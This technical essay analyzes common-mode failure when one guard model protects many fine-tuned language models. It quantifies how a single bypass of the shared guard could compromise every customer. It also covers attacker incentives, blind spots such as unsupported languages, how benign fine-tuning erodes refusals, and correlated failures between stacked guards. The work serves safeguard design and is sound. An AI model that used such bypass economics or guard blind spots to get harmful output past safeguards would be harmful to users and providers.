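# Common-mode failure when one safeguard protects every customized AI model

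## How one safeguard comes to protect many customized models

Companies that want a language model for a particular job usually start with a general one, called the base model, and adapt it, most often by training it further on their own data. The resulting customized model might be a clinic's intake assistant or a bank's support agent. The provider that hosts these models still has to stop them from helping with dangerous or illegal requests, and it can save work by building one safety component and attaching it to all of them. Engineers of aircraft and power plants have long worried about this kind of sharing, because when many systems rely on one part, a single fault in that part can make them all fail together. They call this a common-mode failure.

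A provider might have 1,000 customized models behind one guard model, a separate model that checks prompts or responses and blocks the harmful ones. If someone finds a prompt that gets past the guard, the severity depends on how many of the 1,000 models the prompt works on and whether anything else stops it.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller and narrower set of examples, which shifts the weights a little. A provider can let all of them move, but with 1,000 customers that means storing and running 1,000 complete models. The usual way around this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and learns a correction to it:

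$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a scaling constant, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many. The 8 is the "rank" in "low-rank adaptation". The thin matrices for all the layers make up an adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found in experiments that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind mainly when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

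Since $W$ never changes, a server can store one copy of it and keep many customers' adapters in memory beside it. *Compress then Serve* reports experiments with up to 1,000 adapters, in which a server using compression kept 80% of the throughput it had with one adapter. A provider could therefore realistically serve 1,000 customized models.

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused nearly every harmful request. After 100 ordinary training examples, some gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of these requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage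 points in 84 of them.

The provider could repair each model with extra safety training, but customers retrain whenever they have new data, and each retraining may undo the repair. This creates demand for a fix that the provider can build once and reattach after each retraining.

### Two error rates

The 85.7% above is an attack success rate. Guo and colleagues compute it over a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests, with another language model as the judge of each answer:

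$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge rates the answer to } x \text{ unsafe}]$$

The bracket counts 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of answers that are unsafe. This version involves little attacking, since the requests are sent unaltered. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, use the same name for the share when an attack algorithm first alters each input. A model could easily score 2% on the first version and 60% on the second. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things for reasons of this kind. Rates are usually comparable within one experiment that uses one judge, but often not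 across papers.

The false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that get no answer, measures the opposite error. Any report of an attack success rate should include it, because a guard model that blocked every prompt would have a perfect attack success rate of zero and a false refusal rate of 100%.

### Where the shared protection sits

Customized models inherit some protection because they start from the weights of a base model that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests. Cao and colleagues measured how much of this protection survives fine-tuning. On each original model they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activations at the last word of the request, the probe worked about as well as before on all 138 fine-tuned models,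 including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The models varied in how often they refused. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, while its LoRA-tuned versions ranged from 0.3% to 59%, depending mostly on the training data. Training on general instruction-following examples raised compliance, but training on arithmetic problems or medical exam questions mostly didn't. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change compliance by as much as 26 percentage points. Inherited refusals thus share an origin but vary widely in strength, so two customers using the same base model can't assume they have the same protection.

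The distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives fine-tuning, which also helps to explain why a single fix might suit many models. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of the refusal mechanism in place and disturbs the last steps before the answer. A safety adapter, a small set of added weights meant to restore safe behavior, makes use of this. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) proposes an adapter whose matrices are identical in every customized model of one architecture. Only their strength varies, and it is set by one number for each selected layer.

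A guard model is separate from the customized model, so the provider can put it in front of any model that takes and returns text. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), for example, takes a prompt, or a prompt and its response, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" along with the categories of harm involved. The list of categories is part of the guard's instructions, so a bank might add unauthorized financial advice and a games company might drop profanity. Customers can also choose whether to have responses checked as well as prompts, but the same 8 billion weights do the classifying for all of them.

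### One cause, many failures

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a *common mode failure* (2014) as the failure of two or more systems or components in the same manner because of a single event or cause. Engineers also use the term "common-cause failure". Electropedia's entry for *common cause failures* (2015) doesn't require the same manner of failure, and it notes that such failures make redundancy less effective. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives a flood as an example of a common cause, and a shared software design as a reason systems might fail in a common mode. With a shared guard model, the two ideas nearly coincide because identical weights tend to fail in the same way.

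A common-mode failure can be partial. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 such events in the nuclear industry's international database. Every redundant component failed in 173 of them, and at least two but not all failed in another 267. The rest were milder, with components degraded or beginning to fail.

Such failures become likely in a monoculture, a population of systems that rely on the same component and so share its weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take the idea from biology, where genetic variety protects a population against a single virus, and from computer networks in which every machine runs the same software. The shared guard may well be better than anything the clinic or the bank could have built alone, but the customers as a group can still end up worse off because they all depend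 on it.

### What can fail everywhere at once

A shared guard can fail all 1,000 customers through a deliberate bypass, through a blind spot, or through a faulty update or outage.

A bypass is an input or method that gets harmful output past a safeguard. An attacker who finds one for one customer needn't start the search again for the other 999, because their guard has the same weights. But the customized model still has to comply. Given the spread that Cao and colleagues measured, some of the 1,000 models would probably refuse and others would answer, so a bypass that beats the guard everywhere can still fail to get harmful output from part of the pool. Differences in the customers' category lists might stop the bypass for a few more customers.

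Blind spots in a shared guard can cause failures even without an attacker. NVIDIA lists nine supported languages for its guard, and its scores on five safety test sets range from 66.97 to 95.36. A customer who launches a service in a tenth language uses the guard outside its intended range, as does every other customer in that market. The weakness exists from the first day, but people may not notice it for months. Nuclear plants have had similar hidden faults. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Unit Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022) describes pumps at several sites with the same unsuitable motor connectors, which would have short-circuited only in the steam from a pipe rupture or coolant leak, when the plants would have needed the pumps.

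Faulty updates and outages start on the provider's side. A bad update to the guard may let harmful requests through, or it may block harmless ones, making the false refusal rate jump for 1,000 customers within minutes of each other. If the guard stops responding, the system either lets all requests through unchecked or answers none of them, depending on its design.

Whether customers share a design or a running service matters a great deal for outages. If each customer runs its own copy of the guard, the copies have the same blind spots but don't go down together. Customers of one hosted guard share both the blind spots and the downtime. A safety adapter merged into a model's weights can't go offline separately from the model. Nuclear reactor failures give some idea of the difference between sharing a design and sharing a system. Among the 87 multi-unit events that the OECD Nuclear Energy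 Agency analyzed, identical design accounted for 27, and shared structures or systems, such as a common water intake, for only 10. Yet the shared systems caused four of the nine complete failures. More than half of the 87 events involved pumps and diesel generators, so these proportions are at most a hint for software.

### Across customers and across layers

Safeguard failures can be correlated in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Correlation across customers* is the chance that a harmful request that gets past the safeguard at the clinic also gets past it at the bank. *Correlation across layers* is the chance that a harmful request that gets past one of the clinic's safeguards also gets past the next one. When every customer has the same guard, a request that gets past it at the clinic is almost certain to get past it at the bank. The correlation across layers is still unknown, because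 it depends on what other safeguards are in place.

Nuclear engineers study the two kinds of correlation separately. Multi-unit events, in which one cause affects several reactors, correspond to correlation across customers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Intersystem Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022) covers the counterpart of correlation across layers, single causes that disabled different systems within one plant. The agency found just 25 events for that study, about 1.4% of its database. In some of these events, systems that looked different contained the same type of circuit breaker, so two different products may still not be independent.

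Guard models can have the same problem. NVIDIA made its guard by attaching a rank-8 LoRA adapter to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also a popular base for customized models. If a customer uses that guard to protect a fine-tuned Llama, both the guard and the customized model come from Llama. McDermid and colleagues discuss this case, in which developers fine-tune one underlying model to provide the risk controls, and say that its limitations might affect the customized model and the controls in the same way. They also expect two "different" models trained on the same data to have similar limits.

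Separate development doesn't guarantee independence either. *Research on Diversity and Software Fault Tolerance at the CSR*, an overview from the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, says that defense in depth requires successive barriers not to fall to the same trigger or attack. It also describes experiments in which teams wrote the same program independently, yet the versions failed together more often than they would by chance. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands therefore don't make a system that fails once in a million. Combining versions did help, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

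A provider can reduce either correlation without changing the other. If it gives each of the 1,000 customers a different guard, a bypass found at the clinic may fail at the bank, but the clinic is no better protected because each request there still meets a single guard. If the provider instead keeps the shared guard and adds a second one behind it for everyone, the clinic is safer by an amount that depends on how often the two guards miss the same requests. However, anything that gets past both guards still works against all 1,000 customers.

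## Theory: what sharing a safeguard does to losses across customers

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 5% chance each year of finding a bypass for any given guard, and that a bypass compromises every customized model behind that guard. In practice, some of the models would refuse the harmful request anyway. A provider with 1,000 models should expect 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 compromised models a year on average, whether it puts them all behind one guard or gives each model its own.

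With one shared guard, no single year is close to the average of 50 compromised models. In 19 years out of 20, no models are compromised, and in the remaining year all 1,000 are. With 1,000 guards that fail independently, between 36 and 64 models are compromised in about 19 years out of 20.

### How the spread depends on the number of guards

The provider could also choose something in between, with $K$ guards that each protect an equal share of its $N$ models. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of a bypass for each guard, and $X$ the number of compromised models. Each group of $N/K$ models stands or falls together, so it contributes $(N/K)^2p(1-p)$ to the variance of $X$. If the guards fail independently, these contributions add up:

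$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = K\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^2 p(1-p) = \frac{N^2p(1-p)}{K}$$

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, so the provider needs four times as many guards to halve the standard deviation. The expected number of compromised models is 50 in every row below.

| Number of guards | Standard deviation | Chance that attackers bypass at least one | Chance that they bypass all |
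|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 154 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 109 | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| 20 | 49 | 64% | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 7 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Independence is a strong assumption here. If bypasses of any two guards have a failure correlation of $\rho$, the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = N^2p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{K} + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\rho\right]$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, four guards give a standard deviation of 150 instead of 109. Even 1,000 guards only reduce it to about 120, so a few very different guards can lower the standard deviation more than a thousand similar ones.

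Buying from different vendors doesn't guarantee a low $\rho$. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI models that write, protect or test software may have in common, including training data and the base model. Using different vendors removes one of the six and part of another.

### When the spread matters

If damage is proportional to the number of compromised models, a provider that cares only about average damage has no reason to prefer any row of the table. But damage can grow faster than the number of failures, because a support team that can guide ten customers through an incident can't do the same for 1,000 in one afternoon. If damage grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, expected damage is proportional to the variance plus the square of the mean. That comes to 50,000 units for one guard, 14,375 for four, and about 2,550 for 1,000.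 Expected damage is therefore about 3.5 times as high with one shared guard as with four independent guards. The same arithmetic applies to faulty updates.

Other harms require only one compromised model. For example, someone who wants instructions for making a dangerous chemical can get them from one model and gains nothing from compromising the other 999. For this kind of harm, using four different guards across customers instead of one increases the risk, because the yearly chance that at least one guard fails rises from 5% to about 19%.

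Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, found the same conflict in a motor controller with three encrypted communication channels. An attacker who breaks one channel can read confidential data, but must break two to forge commands. The designer can use the same encryption product for all three channels or a different one for each. If each product has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw that attackers know about, and there are many products to choose from, using three products raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 14.3% but cuts the chance of sabotage from 5% to 0.7%. When flaws are rare, using different products reduces the expected loss only if sabotage does more than twice as much damage as a leak. If three of the seven products on the market have such flaws, sabotage must do more than eight times as much damage.

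A similar threshold exists for the 1,000 models. Suppose the provider suffers one loss if any guard fails and a further loss if every guard fails, with no added loss in between. Four guards are then better than one only if the further loss is more than 2.7 times the first. That seems plausible for fraud against many customers, but much less so for dangerous technical knowledge, since the first leak causes most of the damage.

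### What the attacker gets for one search

The analysis so far has held the 5% constant whatever the provider does, but attackers choose where to spend their effort. *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, says computing differs from biology in this respect, because diseases infect victims at random while a computing monoculture gives people a greater incentive to attack it.

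If each compromised model is worth $100 to a fraudster, a bypass for a guard shared by all 1,000 models is worth $100,000, and a bypass for a guard that covers 250 is worth $25,000. A search with a one-in-five chance of success therefore justifies spending up to $20,000 against the shared guard, but only $5,000 against the smaller one. If more effort finds more bypasses, the shared guard's true yearly risk is above 5%. This extra incentive mostly disappears for an attacker who needs to compromise only one model, because the other 999 are worth nothing to them.

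Gashi and colleagues also modeled how effort turns into success. In their model an attacker searches for secret keys, and the chance of finding one grows in proportion to the number of keys tried. Let $\tau$ be the attacker's effort as a fraction of what a complete search for one key would take. The chances of finding one key and of finding two are

$$Q_1 = \tau, \qquad Q_2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{2}$$

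for $\tau$ up to 1. A 20% chance of finding both keys takes more than three times the effort of a 20% chance of finding one, and a 2% chance takes ten times the effort. Cowan (2003), replying on the Bugtraq security mailing list to a thread called *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, had estimated that two different systems cost an attacker about twice as much as one. In the key-search model, that holds only for an attacker who wants to be certain of success.

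Under this model, variety reduces mass failures without making a single success more likely, which changes the result for harms that need only one success. The 18.5% in the table assumes that each of the four guards faces its own 5% risk, as if from four separate attackers. A single attacker with just enough effort for a 5% chance against one guard does best by attacking the same guard until it breaks, so the chance of breaking at least one of the four remains 5%. The expected number of compromised models falls from 50 to about 13, because the first success now yields only 250 models.

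A public service that many people probe at once is probably closer to the table, as is a case where the flaws already exist and someone knows about them. Guards also differ from keys because what an attacker learns from one guard may help with the next, though Gashi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for keys too. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that assuming vulnerabilities are independent overestimates the effort an attacker needs against diverse software. For pools of AI models, the SAR measure from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues replaces this assumption with a count of the distinct attacks needed.

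### What the defender loses by splitting the budget

Four guards need four sets of training data, tests and engineers. If the provider's budget is fixed, each guard gets a quarter of the money and may be easier to bypass than a single shared guard.

The result depends on how much easier each of the four guards is to break than the single well-funded one. If each guard's yearly risk rises from 5% to 20%, the provider should expect 200 compromised models instead of 50, with a standard deviation of 200, hardly better than the single guard's 218. If the risk rises only to 10%, the provider should expect 100, with a standard deviation of 150. When damage grows with the square of the number of compromised models, four independent guards are still better if each one's risk is below about 14%. When an attacker needs only one success, four guards are worse even at 5% each, unless the attacker's own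 effort is the limiting factor.

There is little evidence about how risk actually varies with budget. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) discuss a similar choice for safety-critical software, between checking one program much more and paying for several versions. They say there are too few data for a usefully precise empirical answer.

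*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to run nearly identical software on all new desktop computers. The experts concluded that concentrating effort on a single configuration would protect against setup mistakes, because specialists could prepare it carefully, but would make attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging. Running different software on different machines was also risky where the machines trusted one another, because an attacker could enter through the weakest one. The experts recommended going ahead with the uniform desktops and adding automatic variation to the programs' internals.

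Guards have settings, such as lists of harm categories. A provider's carefully tested default could prevent many mistakes that 1,000 customers would make when choosing their own settings, but it wouldn't help against a flaw in the guard's weights.

### Exposure and time to repair

The number of compromised models leaves out how long they stay compromised. A simple measure that includes time is

$$\text{exposure} = \text{customers affected} \times \text{time to repair}$$

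Repair time should be measured from the first use of the bypass until the last affected customer has the fix. A two-day bypass of the shared guard causes 2,000 customer-days of exposure, while a two-day bypass of one of four guards causes 500. The expected yearly exposure is $NpT$, where $T$ is the average repair time, so the number of guards, $K$, affects it only if it changes $p$ or $T$. The two-day figure is invented, and realistic repair times have to come from incident records.

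Sharing could shorten $T$. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed using a software monoculture for defense by having identical copies of a program monitor for attacks together and alert one another. A provider with one guard needs only one patch, and a report from the clinic can lead to a fix for the bank before anyone attacks the bank. If four small teams with separate guards each take five days to patch instead of two, expected exposure rises from 100 customer-days a year to 250.

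Sharing a safeguard could also lengthen $T$. In the queueing model of *Correlated failures, diversification, and information security risk management* (2011), machines with the same vulnerabilities fail together and wait for limited repair staff. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* explains that uniform software has a higher expected loss than varied software in this model, so even a firm indifferent to risk should consider diversifying. In insurance or investment, by contrast, diversification leaves the expected loss unchanged and so appeals only to people who dislike risk. The model's result probably applies better to machines that need individual repair than to a hosted guard that the provider can patch once for everyone.

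### The argument over software monocultures

Security researchers had long debated the risks of many computers running the same software before language models were in wide use. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance endangered society because most computers had the same vulnerabilities. Their report cites an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft published the report but said the views were the seven authors' own.

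Geer and colleagues were mainly concerned with cascade failure, in which an attack spreads by itself from machine to machine. The Nimda and Slammer worms moved so fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy, which protects against random faults, from diversification, which limits how far one attack can reach. They claimed that risk was growing faster than the number of computers, and proposed capping any operating system at 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

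Running extra copies of the same guard adds redundancy but not diversity. Delayed patches are also a risk, at least for customers who run their own copies. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months.

The cascade doesn't carry over so easily to customized AI models. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) describes how an attack on one computer turns it from victim into attacker. A clinic's compromised assistant doesn't normally go on to attack a bank's assistant. Someone has to use the bypass against the bank's assistant, so the speed of spread depends on how quickly people share the bypass and how easily they can reach other customers. The claim that risk grows faster than linearly doesn't automatically follow either. In the 1,000-model example, expected compromises rise in proportion to the number of models unless having more models to compromise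 attracts more attackers.

Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft answered Geer in the same issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, arguing that diversity has a cost and that airlines standardize their fleets to save money, even though a design defect could ground every plane. In a separate piece, *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (2003), he also questioned what "essentially the same software" and "cascading failures" meant. He noted that computers already varied in their defenses, such as antivirus software and firewalls, while their interfaces were standard. This argument is hard to apply to a shared guard, because the guard is itself a defense that every customer has in common.

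Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, later found three flaws in its reasoning, which he described in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He noted that the Storm worm had reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because the machines had different protections and settings. He also thought the report had understated the drawbacks of diversity, since one system secured by experts is safer than two managed by less skilled staff. He argued, too, that two varieties are little better than one, and that a mixed network can be as weak as its weakest part.

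Among customized models, the nearest equivalent is variation in the models' own refusals and the customers' settings, which nobody planned as a protection. Schneier's remark about two varieties is too pessimistic about mass failure, at least if the guards are independent, because splitting the 1,000 models between two guards cuts the chance of losing all of them from 5% to 0.25%. He's right that the mixture can be worse for harms that need only one successful attack.

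The two sides later moved closer. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft would scramble parts of Windows Vista's code so that copies differed internally, and that Geer felt vindicated. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, judged a monoculture with automatic diversity a sensible defense. A provider might similarly train several variants of one guard, but it would have to test whether they miss different prompts.

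### When everyone chooses the better algorithm

Sharing can make decisions worse even without an attacker. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, with the firms choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same ranking, even if the ranking is wrong. A human evaluator would have given it an independent opinion of which remaining candidate was best.

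The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first candidate must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival has chosen less accurately, since more good candidates are then left. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer regardless of what the other does, even though the two hires would be better in total if both firms used humans.

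The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or a human. If that firm switches to a human and the rival does too, the rival becomes a weaker competitor and total quality rises. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer it, even though together they are worse off than if both used humans.

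*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, in a more general version of the model, the firms' independent choices always achieve at least half the best possible total value, as long as each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

Neither the theorem nor this limit transfers directly to guards. A candidate hired by one firm is unavailable to the other, but checking a harmful prompt at the clinic doesn't stop the same prompt from reaching the bank. Sharing a guard with the clinic doesn't make the bank's guard less accurate either. Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention a harm to individuals that does apply to guards. An applicant whom the shared algorithm rates poorly may be rejected by every employer. Similarly, a nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses could be wrongly refused by every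 service behind the same guard.

The conflict between individual and collective interests carries over as well, though for a different reason. Each customer who joins the most popular guard makes a bypass of it more valuable, and the other customers bear part of that risk. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012), in *Software diversity*, modeled this with two computer owners who have the same vulnerability. Sharing it costs each of them $c_2$, and switching to different software costs $c_w$. If switching is cheaper than sharing, the best outcome is for exactly one of them to switch, but neither knows whether the other will. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each stays with probability

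$$\frac{c_2+c_w}{2c_2}$$

If switching costs a fifth as much as sharing, each of the two players stays with its current software 60% of the time, and they end up with the same software 52% of the time. Neti and colleagues conclude that cheap alternatives aren't enough and that some coordination would help. A provider that assigns the guards can coordinate by deciding how many customers each guard protects.

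## Theory: how much a second safeguard adds when failures are correlated

A provider that keeps one guard for all 1,000 models can put a second guard behind it, so that a harmful request has to get past both. If each guard misses 5% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, only 0.25% get through. The more often the guards miss the same requests, the higher that share becomes. (The 5% is now a share of requests, whereas in the calculations about losses across customers it was a yearly chance of a bypass.)

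### The joint failure rate

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of harmful requests that the two guards miss, and let $\rho$ be their failure correlation. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the same identity for two programs, with the last term written as a covariance. It follows from the definition of correlation and needs no further assumptions. For two guards that each miss 5%, it gives these results:

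| Correlation $\rho$ | Requests that get past both | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint rate. Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the guards. Halving both miss rates to 2.5% would cut the joint rate to a quarter if the guards were independent, but at $\rho = 0.3$ it would fall only from 1.7% to 0.8%. Once $\rho$ is much larger than the miss rate $p$, the joint rate is roughly $\rho p$.

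A measured $\rho$ is hard to interpret without the guards' miss rates. If one guard misses 5% and the other 20%, $\rho$ can't exceed about 0.46, and at that value the weaker guard catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Two guards that each miss 5% but never miss the same request have a correlation of about −0.05, which looks negligible even though together they miss nothing.

A second guard also refuses some harmless requests. If each guard wrongly blocks 2% of them and either can block a request on its own, the two together block 3.96% of harmless requests when their errors are independent and 2% when their errors coincide completely. Ideally, two guards would miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same harmless ones.

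### The beta-factor model

Engineers with few failure records often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables the whole group, and that the rest are independent. If each component fails with probability $Q$, then for two components

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta Q + \big[(1-\beta)Q\big]^2$$

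With $Q = 5\%$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the joint rate is 1.6%, close to the 1.7% that the identity gives for $\rho = 0.3$. The models differ more when a third guard is added. Under the beta-factor model, a third guard lowers the joint rate only from 1.6% to 1.5%, and adding more guards cannot bring it below 1.5%, because the shared cause defeats them all.

That all-or-nothing assumption is often too pessimistic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) that plant operators have mostly replaced the beta-factor model with the Multiple Greek Letter model, which lets a shared cause disable only some of the components. A second parameter, $\gamma$, is the chance that a shared cause that disables two components also disables a third. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the third guard lowers the joint rate to about 0.8%. The NRC still considers the beta-factor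 model useful where information about common causes is limited, as it is for guard models.

Before using either model, an analyst has to decide which components belong in one group. The NRC often groups emergency diesel generators from several manufacturers, and warns that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. Even different designs can share a weak part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, a common cause affected the packing in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps.

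### Why separately built systems fail together

A shared part isn't necessary for correlated failures. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that it's enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Their model, as Littlewood and colleagues explain it, treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that developers might produce for the task. The difficulty of an input $x$, written $\theta(x)$, is the chance that a program drawn this way fails on it. Two teams that work in complete isolation make two independent draws, so the chance that both programs fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over a random input $X$ gives

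$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta(X))$$

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are hard, and each of two guards independently misses half of those but catches all the others. Each guard then misses 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of requests. Both miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent across all requests. The correlation between their misses is 0.47, even though the guards share no code, data or staff. The first guard misses only hard requests, so when it misses one, the chance that the second guard also misses it rises from 5% to 50%.

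Littlewood and colleagues give an example with four possible programs and five inputs, in which every program handles the most common input correctly. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two independently chosen programs fail together 0.37% of the time. Multiplying their individual failure rates gives 0.003%.

In practice, developers rarely work in isolation. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) extended the model to include influences that affect both teams. Two guards, for example, might share a training set that has an even chance of covering the hard requests well. If it does, each guard misses 10% of them, and otherwise each misses 90%. Each guard still misses half of the hard requests on average, but 41% of them now get past both, up from 25%. The overall joint miss rate rises from 2.5% to 4.1%, so the second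 guard catches less than a fifth of what gets past the first.

Contact between teams can still be worthwhile. Salako and Strigini point out that correcting an error in a shared specification, or testing both programs on the same cases, may improve each program enough to outweigh the extra correlation. Two guard developers might therefore build a better pair of guards by sharing reports of known bypasses, even though sharing makes the guards more alike.

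### When weak spots differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same kind of development process, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption and gave each process its own difficulty function:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X))$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for guard A tend to be easy for guard B, and the pair then misses less than two independent guards would. If A misses half of one tenth of the requests and B misses half of a different tenth, each misses 5% but nothing gets past both. If half of A's hard requests are also hard for B, 1.25% of requests get past both, which is worse than independence but half the rate for two guards with the same hard requests.

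Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, but the case was rather contrived. A more modest conclusion is that, for the same individual failure rates, two safeguards work better together if their weak spots differ at least somewhat.

The two best guards may not make the best pair. Two guards that each miss 8% of requests independently let through 0.64% together, about a quarter of the 2.5% that two 5% guards let through when the same requests are hard for both. But a very different guard can also be too weak to help much. If a 5% guard is paired with one that misses 60% of all requests at random, the pair lets through 3%, which is worse than the 2.5% from two similar 5% guards.

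These results apply when either guard alone can block a request. A provider worried about false refusals might instead use three guards and block a request only when at least two flag it. Littlewood and colleagues warn that, under this kind of majority vote, some combinations of programs developed by different methods are less reliable than three programs developed by one method.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

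In the 1980s, advocates of "N-version programming" hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, for a simplified antimissile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another.

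Every program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program to avoid filtering out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

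Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of these eight programs failed at once. From the individual failure rates, independence would predict only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson tested the difference with

$$z = \frac{K-nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}$$

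where $K$ is the 1,255 observed cases, $n$ is the million inputs, and $P$ is the chance that two or more independent programs fail on one input. A value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The result was 100.51.

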